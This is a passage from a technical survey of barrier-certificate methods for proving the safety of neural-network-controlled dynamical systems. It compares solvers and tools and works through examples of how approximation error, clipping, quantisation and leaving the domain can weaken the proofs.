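The search for a barrier certificate is bilinear because the term λB in the Lie constraint multiplies two unknown polynomials. The pairs (B, λ) that satisfy the constraint may then form a non-convex set. For example, bl ≥ 1 holds at b = l = 2 and at b = l = −2, but not at their midpoint, b = l = 0. A solver that improves its guess in small steps can then get stuck, even if a solution exists elsewhere.

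### Fixing one factor at a time

The simplest approach is to choose λ before the search. Solving a single semidefinite program then either finds B or shows that none exists for that λ and those degrees. This condition is stricter than the theorem's, because a fixed λ requires LB > λB at every state of D, not only where B = 0.

In the example from the previous section, dx/dt = x + u with p(x) = −3x + x³, μ = 0.285 and B = r² − x², the choice λ = −1 works well. With ν = 1 and the multiplier 2x² for the domain constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0, the expression in the Lie constraint becomes

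(x − ε)² + r² − 0.0812 − δ₂,

which is a sum of squares for every r from 0.5 to 0.9 if δ₂ is at most 0.16. With λ = 0, the search fails for every r, because an outward error of 0.285 makes LB negative at x = 0.1. It also fails with λ = −10. At x = 1, LB can be as low as 1.43, while λB is at least 1.9 for every r below 0.9.

A good value of λ also depends on how fast the system moves. If one measures time in milliseconds instead of seconds, λ = −1 becomes −0.001. In practice one tries several values.

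Alternation starts with some λ, solves for B, then fixes that B while solving for a better λ, and so on. Each step is a semidefinite program. The previous pair remains valid at each step, so an objective such as the size of the certified initial set never gets worse. But alternation needs a first λ for which some B exists, and in the example −10 is not such a λ. It can also stall. Suppose one wants to maximise the smaller of 2a − b and 2b − a, with a and b between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0 the value is 0, and changing either number alone makes it negative, so alternation stays there even though a = b = 1 gives 1.

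### Solving for both, or learning B first

A bilinear solver optimises B and λ together. PENBMI, the one that appears most often in this literature, is a Matlab package that combines penalty and barrier terms with an augmented Lagrangian method. It searches locally, so it can miss a solution that exists.

In the fourth approach, a neural network produces a candidate B, and the solver finds only λ and the other multipliers. *Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Continuous Systems* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2023) did this with networks of a special structure. B is then a known polynomial, so the final check is a linear matrix inequality, the kind of constraint that a semidefinite program handles. *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to hybrid systems, which switch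 between several sets of differential equations, with a tool called SynHbc.

1. A small network multiplies the outputs of its layers together instead of applying tanh or ReLU, so its output is a polynomial in the state. Training adjusts B and λ together to satisfy the barrier conditions at sampled states.
2. The solver takes this B as given and searches for the multipliers, including a new λ. For a system without switching, the problem splits into three separate programs, one each for the initial set, the unsafe set and the Lie condition.
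3. If a program fails, polynomial optimisation looks for the state that violates the condition most. The tool samples states between this one and the zero level set of B, keeps those that also violate the condition, and encloses them in the smallest possible ellipsoid. It then draws new training states from the ellipsoid.

In an example with three states, the first candidate B was about −1.7 at a state on the edge of the initial set, where it should have been non-negative. SynHbc found a valid B after two iterations. On eight test systems, SynHbc took 2 to 7 iterations when it drew 100 states from the ellipsoid and 2 to 13 when it used only the worst state.

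Learning removes the product λB from the solver's problem. This does not weaken the proof, because the solver still checks every condition over the whole set, so a poor candidate only wastes time.

Zhao and colleagues ran SynHbc and four alternatives on 36 systems with 2 to 23 states, with a one-hour limit each. FOSSIL learns a neural barrier and checks it with dReal, and SynNBC is the tool from 2023. They tried the fixed-multiplier method ten times per system, with multipliers of degree up to 2.

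| Method | Systems solved | States in the largest system solved |
|---|---|---|
| SynHbc | 34 | 23 |
| FOSSIL | 17 | 15 |
| Fixed multipliers | 17 | 15 |
| PENBMI | 16 | 8 |
| SynNBC | 13 | 19 |

The authors ran the comparison themselves, and SynNBC cannot handle the ten hybrid systems in the set. The individual results are less one-sided than the totals. Fixed multipliers were faster than SynHbc on all 17 systems they solved. For a system with 13 states, they took 12 seconds, while SynHbc took 37 seconds and PENBMI took more than an hour. SynHbc timed out on two systems, with three and four states, that PENBMI solved in 2 and 5 seconds.

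PENBMI also failed on four systems with two to six states for which a fixed multiplier was enough. If the degrees match, a certificate with a fixed multiplier also solves the bilinear problem, so these failures probably come from the local search. It therefore makes sense to try a few fixed multipliers first, since they take little compute, and then a learned B or a bilinear solver.

The 36 systems have no neural controllers, so their Lie conditions contain no surrogate and no error variable. The results show how well the methods handle λB, but the methods were not tested on an approximated network.

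### Retraining the controller until the proof succeeds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did use neural controllers in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*. Their tool, SRLBC, trains a controller, tries to prove it safe, and uses a failed proof to guide the next round of training. Each round has four steps.

Deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method, trains the controller on simulated trajectories that start from a grid of initial states. The reward at each step is the distance from the unsafe set. No barrier certificate is available in the first round.

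The tool replaces the network with a polynomial p and an error bound μ. Yang and colleagues describe p as a Bernstein polynomial and cite the Lipschitz formula for its error.

The certification step searches for the largest set of the same shape as the initial set X₀ that it can certify as safe. If X₀ is a ball or a box, a single number γ sets the size. (This γ is unrelated to the tolerance radius.) The condition on the initial set becomes that B − σ(γ − g) is SOS, where g ≤ γ describes the scaled set. This adds a second bilinear product, σγ, to the existing λB. PENBMI maximises γ over B and all the multipliers at once. If the resulting set contains X₀, the controller is safe and the loop ends.

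Bisection on γ would remove the product σγ, because a certificate for one value of γ also works for every smaller value. This would require solving one problem for each value tried. There is no similar shortcut for λB.

If the certified set is too small, B may be negative on part of X₀. To repair B, a quadratic program then looks for the smallest change to its coefficients that makes it non-negative on X₀ and negative on the unsafe set. The program enforces both conditions at grid points with spacing 0.05 and adds a margin for the states in between. The margin uses the gradient of the old B, so it is inexact, but this does no harm because the next round computes a new certificate. The repaired B usually violates the Lie condition under the current controller, so the tool retrains the controller to fit the new B. During retraining, whenever a simulated state has |B| < 0.1 and LB ≤ 0, the reward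 falls by |LB|, up to a fixed limit.

The loop changes the network, so it suits building a safe controller rather than checking one that must stay unchanged. It may also run forever. Yang and colleagues point out that a valid output is provably correct, but that a certificate may not exist or may need multipliers of higher degree than the search allows.

Their worked example is an oscillator with two states,

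dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂ + u,

on the domain [−3, 3]². The initial set is a disc of radius 1.1 around (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (−1, −1). For the first controller, the surrogate was a cubic with μ = 0.05. PENBMI found a quadratic B that certified a disc of radius 0.90, about two thirds of the required area. The repair mainly changed the coefficient of x₁², from −4.53 to −0.90. After retraining, the second controller, with two hidden layers of 20 sigmoid neurons, had a certified radius of 1.105, just above the 1.1 required. The new B differed from the repaired one by less than 0.5 in every coefficient, so in this case the retraining did nearly what the repair asked for.

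### Two gaps in the example

The stated μ of 0.05 cannot come from the Lipschitz formula. Between the states (−3, 2) and (−3, 3), the cubic rises by 2.23. A network within 0.05 of it rises by at least 2.13, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2.13. On a domain of width 6, with degree 3 in each variable, the formula gives a bound of at least 5.2, about a hundred times the published value. The cubic also lacks terms such as x₁²x₂², which a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each variable would normally contain. Yang and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the cubic or the bound. The bound may well be correct, but readers cannot check it from the paper, and the proof for the network depends on it.

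The second gap is that Yang and colleagues claim safety for unlimited time, but their definition of safety covers a trajectory only until it leaves the domain D. The first controller's certified disc includes the state (2.4, 0), where x₁³/3 − x₁ is 2.21 and the surrogate adds 0.26. Both terms push the state to the right, and it leaves D at x₁ = 3. The certificate is valid but does not cover what happens afterwards. For the second controller, the set where B ≥ 0 also touches the edge of D, so its proof has the same gap.

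### The benchmark table

Yang and colleagues compared SRLBC with nncontroller, the tool from *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). nncontroller trains a controller and a neural barrier together, then verifies the barrier. They ran both tools themselves, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The table gives total times in seconds.

| System | States | Hidden layers × neurons (SRLBC) | Degree of B (SRLBC) | SRLBC | nncontroller |
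|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 2 | 55 | 21 |
| C2 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 2 | 38 | 8 |
| C3 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 2 | 36 | 7 |
| C4 | 2 | 4 × 20 | 4 | 39 | 7 |
| C5 | 3 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 56 | 32 |
| C6 | 4 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 46 | 79 |
| C7 | 4 | 5 × 30 | 4 | 41 | 185 |
| C8 | 5 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 423 | 2,217 |
| C9 | 6 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 383 | Failed |
| C10 | 6 | 5 × 30 | 4 | 943 | Failed |
| C11 | 7 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 1,829 | Failed |
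| C12 | 9 | 5 × 30 | 2 | 6,209 | Failed |

SRLBC needed at most three rounds on each system. Yang and colleagues also report a polynomial system with 12 states, which took 54,314 seconds (about 15 hours). nncontroller failed on that system.

Yang and colleagues report that SRLBC was about 3.5 times as fast on average over the eight systems that both tools solved. Most of this gap comes from C8. Without it, the averages are 44 seconds for SRLBC and 48 for nncontroller, and nncontroller was faster on all five systems with two or three states. The stronger evidence for SRLBC is that nncontroller solved no system with more than five states. They attribute this to nncontroller's training data, which come from a mesh that grows exponentially with the number of states.

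The table gives no error bounds or surrogate degrees. This omission matters most for the larger systems. A Bernstein polynomial that depends on all nine states of C12 normally has a total degree of at least nine. With a quadratic B and one error variable, the Lie constraint would have degree 10 and require a 3,003 × 3,003 Gram matrix and 184,756 equations. PENBMI could hardly have solved a problem of that size in under two hours. The surrogates presumably had a much lower degree, as in the worked example, which leaves a larger error to bound. The times therefore show that the search for B can succeed for a nine-state system if μ is correct.

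### Candidates for an SMT solver

Another approach uses the polynomial system only to generate candidate barrier functions. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver then searches for a state that violates one of the barrier conditions. If it proves that no such state exists, the candidate is confirmed.

*Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) presents an early method for neural controllers that uses no surrogate. A linear program fits a function to simulated trajectories, and one of the function's level sets becomes the candidate barrier. An SMT solver then checks the barrier conditions. The test case was a simple car model that a neural network steers along a path.

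In *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations*, Sha, Chen and colleagues (2021) replace the network with a polynomial that has a bounded error, generate candidate barrier certificates from the approximated system, and use SMT solvers to check which are real certificates. They report an advantage over the best earlier work in their own comparison on a set of benchmarks.

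Whether μ must be rigorous depends on what the SMT solver checks. If it checks the network itself, μ can be an estimate, because an inaccurate surrogate can lead to bad candidates but not to a false proof. However, the solver then has to handle every neuron, and computation time rises steeply with the size of the network and the number of states. If it checks the polynomial with its error variable, the problem is smaller, but the proof needs a rigorous μ, as it does with sums of squares.

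### Neural barriers

NetBC also drops the requirement that B be a polynomial. In *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks*, Zhao, Chen and Zhao (2022) train a neural network to serve as the barrier certificate for a system with a neural controller. They describe the tool as more effective and scalable than the existing polynomial method. The claim is plausible because a neural B can curve around an unsafe set in ways that a quadratic cannot, but it too rests on their own comparison.

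SynHbc's tests suggest that checking such a barrier can become the bottleneck. On eight systems without neural controllers, Zhao and colleagues compared their polynomial barriers with ReLU barriers checked by an SMT solver. The ReLU barriers trained in under two seconds on the four systems this combination solved. But the SMT check timed out on systems with six, eight and thirteen states, all of which the polynomial barriers solved in about a minute or less. This explains why later work kept a polynomial B and used the network only to find it. It does not contradict NetBC's results, which come from a different method on different systems.

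Loops that alternate between training and checking have no general guarantee of ending. *Learning Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (2024) notes that a new candidate may be no closer to a valid one than the last. Its method trains the barrier network in the usual way, then uses counterexamples to adjust only the last linear layer, and this second step is guaranteed to terminate. With the earlier layers fixed, B is a weighted sum of known functions, like a polynomial with given monomials, so the last step resembles the convex search for B. The procedure can still end without a valid B, because the fixed layers may not allow one.

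### Learned barriers for neural controllers

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024) extended the learn-then-check approach to systems with neural controllers in *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, which combines learned candidate certificates with sum-of-squares verification.

NBCRL, a 2025 tool by Zhao and colleagues, adds a retraining loop. It starts with a controller from reinforcement learning and trains a neural barrier for the controller's polynomial inclusion. If the sum-of-squares check fails, NBCRL uses the failed barrier as a penalty in the reward for the next controller. SRLBC has the same structure, but it finds the barrier with a bilinear solver and repairs a failed barrier with a quadratic program before feeding it back.

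GitHub user mxrush129 published the code as *NBCRL*. In its example settings for the first benchmark, the barrier network has one hidden layer of 10 neurons and trains on batches of 500 samples. The tool runs up to ten rounds of controller training and stops early if it finds a valid barrier. The settings do not include an error bound.

*Learning Aided Safe Controller Synthesis with Formal Guarantees* (2025) uses a different kind of certificate. It trains the controller by reinforcement learning and then learns a vector barrier certificate, a set of barrier functions that together prove safety. This gives the search more freedom than a single barrier function B.

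NBCRL's largest system has 12 states, the same as the largest that SRLBC solved in 2021. SynHbc handled a 23-state system without a neural controller in 33 minutes, 99% of which went into the final check.

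## How much does approximation error weaken the proof?

The search for a barrier certificate is conservative, so it can fail on a safe system. When it fails, the engineer cannot tell from the solver's output whether the controller is unsafe, the surrogate is poor, or the search was unlucky.

### A safe system that the method rejects

The safety proof for dx/dt = x + u with the controller −3 tanh(x) had a comfortable margin. Suppose the gain is lowered to 1.2, so that k(x) = −1.2 tanh(x), with the same domain [−1, 1], initial set |x| ≤ 0.5 and unsafe set 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 1. The closed loop is still safe, because 1.2 tanh(|x|) is larger than |x| for 0 < |x| < 0.790, so every trajectory that starts in the initial set moves towards zero. The safety margin at a state is the speed of this inward motion, which at |x| = 0.5 is 1.2 tanh(0.5) − 0.5 = 0.0545.

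The cubic Taylor polynomial p(x) = −1.2x + 0.4x³ gives a margin of 0.2|x| − 0.4|x|³, which is 0.05 at |x| = 0.5 and decreases beyond that. The polynomial's largest error on the domain is 0.114, at |x| = 1. Any barrier must cross zero somewhere between |x| = 0.5 and |x| = 0.9, and the margin at the crossing must exceed the error bound. The margin is at most 0.05 in that range, so the proof fails.

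A more complicated B would not help, because no proof can cover every controller within the error bound if one of them is unsafe. The controller p(x) + 0.114 also satisfies the bound, and it moves the state from 0.5 to 0.9 in less than four seconds.

### Where the margin goes

The table follows the margin at |x| = 0.5 as the assumptions about the error become cruder.

| What the proof assumes about k(x) − p(x) | Guaranteed margin at \|x\| = 0.5 |
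|---|---|
| Its exact value | 0.0545 |
| Its exact size at each state, with either sign | 0.0455 |
| At most 0.114, the largest error in the domain | −0.064 |
| At most 0.16, the Lagrange bound on that error | −0.110 |

The first loss, 0.009, arises because the real error is a fixed function of the state, while the proof treats it as a free disturbance. Here the network pushes towards zero slightly harder than the cubic does, so the error of 0.0045 helps, but the proof assumes an error of the same size in the harmful direction. In general, the Lie derivative is a + bε, as before. Its true value is a + b(k − p) and the guaranteed value is a − μ|b|, so the loss is between zero and 2μ|b|. More solver time cannot reduce this loss for a fixed polynomial and a symmetric interval, but a more accurate polynomial can, because the loss is proportional to μ.

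Using one bound for the whole domain weakens the proof far more, by about 0.109. The error at |x| = 1 is 25 times the error at |x| = 0.5, yet it sets the bound everywhere. Computing μ more carefully does not help, since 0.114 is already the exact maximum. Reducing the loss requires a bound that varies with the state or a smaller domain.

The last row adds the looseness of the bound. The Lagrange formula uses only the largest fifth derivative of tanh and overestimates the maximum error by 40%. More computation removes this loss, because splitting the domain brings the bound from any of the rigorous methods closer to 0.114, though never below it. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that the tightest possible interval bounds are generally intractable to compute. Mazouz and colleagues note that one extra over-approximation in their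 stochastic barrier program strictly lowers the safety probability they can guarantee.

The limited degree of B and its multipliers can make the search fail even if the error is zero. For example, suppose B = r² − x², λ is a constant, and the network itself is used instead of a polynomial approximation. At x = 0, the system has an equilibrium and B is positive, so the condition LB > λB requires λ < 0. At x = 1, the state moves outwards, LB is −0.172 and B is negative, so the condition requires λ > 0, and no constant satisfies both. A linear λ also fails because it would have to be positive at −1 and 1 but negative at 0, whereas a quadratic λ works.

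Raising the degrees reduces this loss but makes the semidefinite program larger. The bilinear solver's local search adds a further loss, and restarting from other points does not reliably reduce it.

### Bounding the error where it matters

The Lie condition applies only to states with B = 0, so a large error near |x| = 1 does not matter if B has no zeros there. We can use this to prove safety on a smaller domain, by replacing D with [−0.6, 0.6] and declaring its two end points unsafe. A certificate then shows that no trajectory from the initial set reaches the edge of the smaller domain, so none can reach the original unsafe set either.

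On |x| ≤ 0.6 the error of the Taylor cubic is at most 0.011. With B = 0.3025 − x², the barrier lies at |x| = 0.55, where the polynomial's margin is 0.043, and the proof succeeds. The smaller domain also excludes the states that move outwards, so the constant multiplier λ = −0.1 is enough.

The smaller domain must be chosen before the barrier is known, yet it has to contain the barrier. One can search for a candidate B using an optimistic error bound, compute a rigorous bound on a region around B's zero level set, and solve again with the rigorous bound. If the region is too small, there may be no barrier inside it, for instance because trajectories swing far out before they settle.

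For smooth functions, error bounds tighten quickly as the box shrinks. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) encloses the physical model on a box by its first-order Taylor terms and a remainder of at most ½ρᵀHρ, where ρ lists the half-widths of the box in the states and inputs, and H bounds the absolute second derivatives on the box. Halving every side divides this bound by at least four, because ρ appears twice and H cannot grow on a smaller box.

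A bound that varies with the state removes the need to guess the region. For the Taylor cubic, the bound 0.114x⁴ holds on the whole domain and equals 0.007 at |x| = 0.5. Another remedy is to keep the constant bound and choose a better polynomial. Multiplying the near-minimax cubic for tanh by −1.2 and rounding the coefficients gives p(x) = −1.171x + 0.263x³, whose error is below 0.006 on [−1, 1].

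| Surrogate and error bound | Guaranteed margin at \|x\| = 0.5 | Barrier possible up to \|x\| = |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor cubic, 0.114 on the domain | −0.064 | No barrier |
| Taylor cubic, 0.011 on \|x\| ≤ 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.60 |
| Taylor cubic, 0.114x⁴ | 0.043 | 0.65 |
| Taylor polynomial of degree 5, 0.0461 on the domain | 0.009 | 0.60 |
| Near-minimax cubic, 0.006 on the domain | 0.047 | 0.788 |
| The network itself | 0.055 | 0.790 |

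The last column also limits how large an initial set the method could certify. The near-minimax cubic comes within 0.002 of the true limit, and the solver handles it at the same cost as the Taylor cubic. Its certificate is short enough to write down. Take B = 0.36 − x², λ = 0.526x² − 0.05, ν = 10 and δ₂ = 0.01, with no multiplier for the domain. The expression in the Lie constraint becomes

10(ε − 0.1x)² + 0.00264x² + 0.00764,

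which is a sum of squares. The other two conditions reduce to positive constants, so these identities prove safety for the controller that the Taylor cubic could not handle.

If no certificate covers the full error, a weaker guarantee may still be available. Suppose the polynomial controller satisfies LB ≥ −αB for some α > 0, including at states slightly outside the barrier, and the error changes LB by at most βμ. Then LB ≥ −αB − βμ, which is positive wherever B is below −βμ/α. The state can therefore cross the barrier, but B cannot fall below that value.

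*Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) uses a result of this kind, called input-to-state safety, for networks that imitate a safe control law, and concludes that the closed loop is close to safe. That conclusion proves safety only if the enlarged set still avoids the unsafe states. Input-to-state safety doesn't help with the Taylor cubic, whose error bound is 0.114, because the margin stays below that value everywhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

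### Computing the tolerance first

In their paper on Bayesian networks, Zeng and colleagues compute the tolerance radius around p before they examine the network, which reverses the usual order.

Zeng and colleagues compute the tolerance radius by maximising γ subject to the same three SOS constraints as before, with ν(γ² − ε²) in place of ν(μ² − ε²) in the Lie constraint. The unknowns are γ, the coefficients of B and all the multipliers. The products λB and νγ² make the problem bilinear, and they solve it with PENBMI. Bisection on γ could replace the second product with a series of simpler problems, as with the size of the initial set. The optimised value γ* can be smaller than the true tolerance radius, because the SOS conditions are stricter than the original ones and the solver searches only locally. It is still safe to use, since any γ that satisfies the constraints comes with a valid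 B.

The remaining task is to show that the network stays inside the tube p(x) ± γ* on the whole domain. Zeng and colleagues split the domain into cells, evaluate the error at the centre c of each cell, and accept the cell if

|k(c) − p(c)| + L · √n · δ ≤ γ*.

L is the sum of the local Lipschitz constants of k and p on the cell, and δ is the partition size. If δ is the side length of a cell, √n · δ is its full diagonal, and half of that would be enough, as in the grid method. If every cell passes, the certificate found in the first step applies to the network.

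In the gain-1.2 example, the tolerance radius around the Taylor cubic is 0.05. The network leaves this tube for |x| > 0.83, so the check fails, although no barrier lies that far out. Reversing the order therefore does not remove the drawback of using a single bound for the whole domain. It does make the failure more informative, because the check identifies the cells where the polynomial is too inaccurate and the accuracy it needs there. Around the near-minimax cubic, the tolerance radius is 0.0526, about nine times the error of the fit.

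If a polynomial p has tolerance radius γ, its certificate also covers every controller within γ − η of any polynomial q that differs from p by at most η on the domain, because the tube of radius γ − η around q lies inside the tube of radius γ around p. The same argument works with the network at the centre. If a certificate covers every controller within γₖ of the network, any surrogate with an error below γₖ/2 must succeed, apart from limits on degree. In the example γₖ is 0.0545, so an error below 0.027 is sufficient. The Taylor polynomial of degree 5 succeeds with a larger bound, 0.0461, because its actual error at |x| = 0.5 is only about 0.0005, so its margin there is almost the same as the network's.

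### Random weights and the published radii

Zeng and colleagues verify networks with random weights, so the tube must cover both the difference between p and the network with mean weights and the variation of the weights around their means. Their algorithm draws up to 5,000 weight vectors from the trained distribution and puts a small box around each. It accepts a box only if every network with weights in the box passes the check on every cell. To test this, it maximises the error at each cell's centre and the Lipschitz constant over the box. The union of the accepted boxes is the safe weight set. The weights may change continuously within this set while the system runs, because the Lie condition holds at each state for every error in the tube.

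A one-neuron example shows how approximation error and weight changes compete for the same tolerance. Let k(x) = −w tanh(x), with w near 1.2 and the near-minimax cubic as the surrogate. The fit error uses 0.006 of the 0.0526 tolerance, and the rest is available for changes in the weight. A change of Δw moves the output by at most 0.762|Δw| on the domain, so the tube covers weights within about 0.061 of 1.2. The weight could actually fall by 0.118 before the system became unsafe, and any increase is safe.

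*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) looks for a single box around the mean weights. The method trains a second network to represent a set of states that the system cannot leave, checks it with mixed-integer programming, and enlarges the weight box until the check fails or time runs out. Zeng and colleagues later reused its three benchmarks and added six nonlinear systems. In their results below, σ is the standard deviation of a weight, and "all" marks networks whose first layer is also random.

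| System | States | Degree of p | Degree of B | γ | Half-width of the box around the mean weights | Half-width in Lechner and colleagues | Probability of the safe weight set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0σ | 2σ | 0.93 |
| Unstable linear system (all) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.3σ | 0.5σ | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4σ | 2σ | 0.96 |
| Pendulum (all) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.4σ | 1.5σ | 0.82 |
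| Collision avoidance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.4σ | 2σ | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance (all) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0σ | 1.5σ | 0.95 |
| Dubins car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.6σ | – | 0.96 |
| Oscillator | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.0σ | – | 0.98 |
| Academic 3D | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.7σ | – | 0.96 |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 3.0σ | – | 0.96 |
| Chesi 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.9σ | – | 0.96 |
| LALO20, a biochemical oscillator | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.9σ | – | 0.95 |

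The values of γ run from 0.1 to 1.8, but they do not rank the systems by robustness, because γ has the units of the control input and is only meaningful relative to the size of that input. In the one-state example, the tolerance radius around the Taylor cubic is 1.089 for gain 3 and 0.05 for gain 1.2, or 48% and 5% of the largest control outputs (2.28 and 0.91). The paper gives no input ranges, so it is unclear whether 0.1 is generous or tight for the system with seven states. The two pendulum rows can be compared with each other because both controllers apply a torque to the same pendulum. The closed loop tolerates more than twice as much error around the second surrogate.

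The table doesn't show how closely the polynomials fit. Each verified box contains the mean weights, so the network with those weights stays within γ of p, but it is unclear how much of γ the fitting error uses and how much is left for variation in the weights. An engineer who deploys a single fixed network can use the whole tolerance for fitting error, so a lower degree or a coarser partition than in these experiments may be enough.

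The comparison with the earlier method is less direct than it appears in the table, because Lechner and colleagues verify discrete-time systems while Zeng and colleagues treat continuous ones. The weight boxes still differ most where all layers are random, and there a small difference in half-width changes the probability a lot. For the linear system, the earlier box with half-width 0.5σ has a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴¹, which reflects the number of weights more than any danger in the controller. A single weight stays within 0.5σ of its mean with probability 0.38, so 97 independent weights all do so with roughly the published probability.

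Zeng and colleagues say that dividing the state space is the part of their method that most needs to become faster. With ten cells per axis, a system with seven states needs ten million cells for each weight box that passes. If the domain has sides of length 1, the allowance in their check is 0.1 · √7 · L, or 0.26L, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires L below 0.38 even if the error at the centre is zero. Wider domains or steeper controllers need more cells.

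### Degree against error

If the tube is too narrow for the fit, the obvious remedy is a polynomial of higher degree. How much this reduces the error depends on the network, and the added computation depends mainly on the number of states. The table gives the best possible errors on [−1, 1] for single neurons, next to the size of one Lie condition for seven states. The figures are for B of degree 4, one input that enters through a constant matrix, and a proof that checks the two ends of the error interval separately. The times are for a dense solver, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of equations.

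| Degree of p | Error for tanh(x) | Error for max(0, x) | Gram matrix side | Equations | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.063 | 120 | 1,716 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.034 | 330 | 6,435 | 53 |
| 7 | 0.00003 | 0.023 | 792 | 19,448 | 1,456 |

Raising the degree from 3 to 5 can be worthwhile for a smooth neuron that responds to one state if the cubic error is just above the tolerance. The same step reduces the error only by a factor of about 3 for a neuron with equal weights on all seven states, and by less than half for a ReLU kink. In those two cases, splitting the domain or letting the bound vary with the state usually works better.

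Even-degree surrogates are a poor choice here. With B of degree 4, a quartic surrogate gives a Lie derivative of degree 7, which the SOS constraint rounds up to 8, so the solver's problem is as large as for a quintic. Similarly, in most rows of the published results, p and B are both quadratic, and a cubic p would have fitted into the same Gram matrix if the input enters through a constant matrix.

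Extra accuracy helps little once μ is small compared with the tolerance. In the gain-1.2 example, the near-minimax cubic guarantees a margin of 0.047 at |x| = 0.5 and the true margin is 0.0545, so a degree-5 polynomial could add at most 0.008. A controller with a larger margin would add more than that and would also permit a lower-degree polynomial.

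## When does the proof hold for the deployed network?

A certificate for p(x) + ε carries over to the network k because, on the domain D, the network's output is always one of the values that the proof allows. In practice, the machine may run something other than k, trajectories may leave D, the solver satisfies the inequalities only approximately, and the differential equation is only a model of the real system. Any one of these can break the proof.

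Most of the examples below use the system dx/dt = x + u on [−1, 1], with initial set |x| ≤ 0.5, unsafe set 0.9 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, controller k(x) = −3 tanh(x), surrogate p(x) = −3x + x³ and error bound μ = 0.285.

### The function that runs

Control software usually rescales the state before it reaches the network, and the actuator limits the network's output, so k must include both steps. Suppose the software divides x by 10, but the engineer bounds the error for −3 tanh(x). The deployed controller is −3 tanh(x/10), which is close to −0.3x, so the state grows at a rate of 0.7 and moves from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 0.8 seconds. The engineer can fix this by treating the rescaling as an extra linear layer, which adds no remainder to a Taylor model. Reinforcement-learning software sometimes keeps updating its scaling constants while the system runs, and the engineer must freeze them before computing the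 bound.

Clipping can do the same damage. If the motor delivers at most 0.4 in either direction, a state at 0.5 moves outwards at speed 0.1 and reaches 0.9 after 1.6 seconds. A limit of c is easy to include, because

clip(u) = −c + max(0, u + c) − max(0, u − c),

which amounts to two more ReLU neurons. Often even this is unnecessary. If |p(x)| ≤ c on the whole domain, clipping the network's output can only bring it closer to p(x), so the old μ remains valid. Here |p| is at most 2, so any limit of 2 or more leaves the proof intact, even though the network's own output reaches 2.28.

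Converting a network to low precision changes its weights. In the example where the Taylor cubic failed, the closed loop with gain 1.2 is safe. Rounding that gain to the nearest multiple of ½ gives 1, and the closed loop becomes ẋ = x − tanh(x). This is positive for every x > 0, so the state drifts from 0.5 to 0.9 in about five seconds. To cover the rounded network, the engineer can either compute μ for it directly or add to the original μ the largest difference between the two networks' outputs on D.

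Another mistake is to verify p alone and then run k. For the gain of 1.2, the simplest surrogate is the tangent at zero, p(x) = −1.2x. Under this polynomial dx/dt = −0.2x, and B = 0.77 − x² proves safety even for the larger initial set |x| ≤ 0.85. The network's control is weaker than the tangent's, so at x = 0.85 it gives dx/dt = 0.021, and the state enters the unsafe set in less than two seconds. The proof for p is correct but does not apply to k. Including the error variable would have exposed the problem, because the tangent's error on D is 0.286 and the margin at the barrier is only 0.18. Deploying p instead would change the controller.

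### Every state, and what happens outside the domain

If μ comes from random samples, the final claim is at most probabilistic, however rigorous the rest of the proof is. The same is true if the certificate is learned from random samples. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a neural barrier on a finite number of sampled trajectories and derives a probabilistic guarantee for trajectories outside the sample, which is weaker than proving that all of them are safe.

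Even a rigorous bound covers only D. The definition of safety in Yang and colleagues has the same limit, and Wu and colleagues assume outright that trajectories never leave. The following system meets all the conditions of the barrier theorem and still reaches its unsafe set:

dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁,

with D = [1, 3] × [−1, 1]. The state circles anticlockwise around the origin, which lies outside D. Let X₀ be a small disc around (2, 0.5) and Xᵤ a small disc around (2, −0.5), and take B = x₂. B is positive on X₀ and negative on Xᵤ, and its Lie derivative is x₁, which is at least 1 on D. Yet a trajectory from (2, 0.5) leaves D through the top, goes round the origin and arrives at (2, −0.5) after 5.8 seconds.

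The repair is to declare the edge of D unsafe, as in the earlier proof on |x| ≤ 0.6. If the inequalities hₗ ≥ 0 describe D, this adds one condition for each l, namely that

−B − δ₁ − τₗhₗ − Σ κⱼhⱼ (summed over j ≠ l)

is SOS. The κⱼ are SOS multipliers, but τₗ can be any polynomial because hₗ is zero on that part of the edge. In the circling example, B = x₂ now fails because it is positive on the top edge, and no other B can succeed, since the trajectory does leave.

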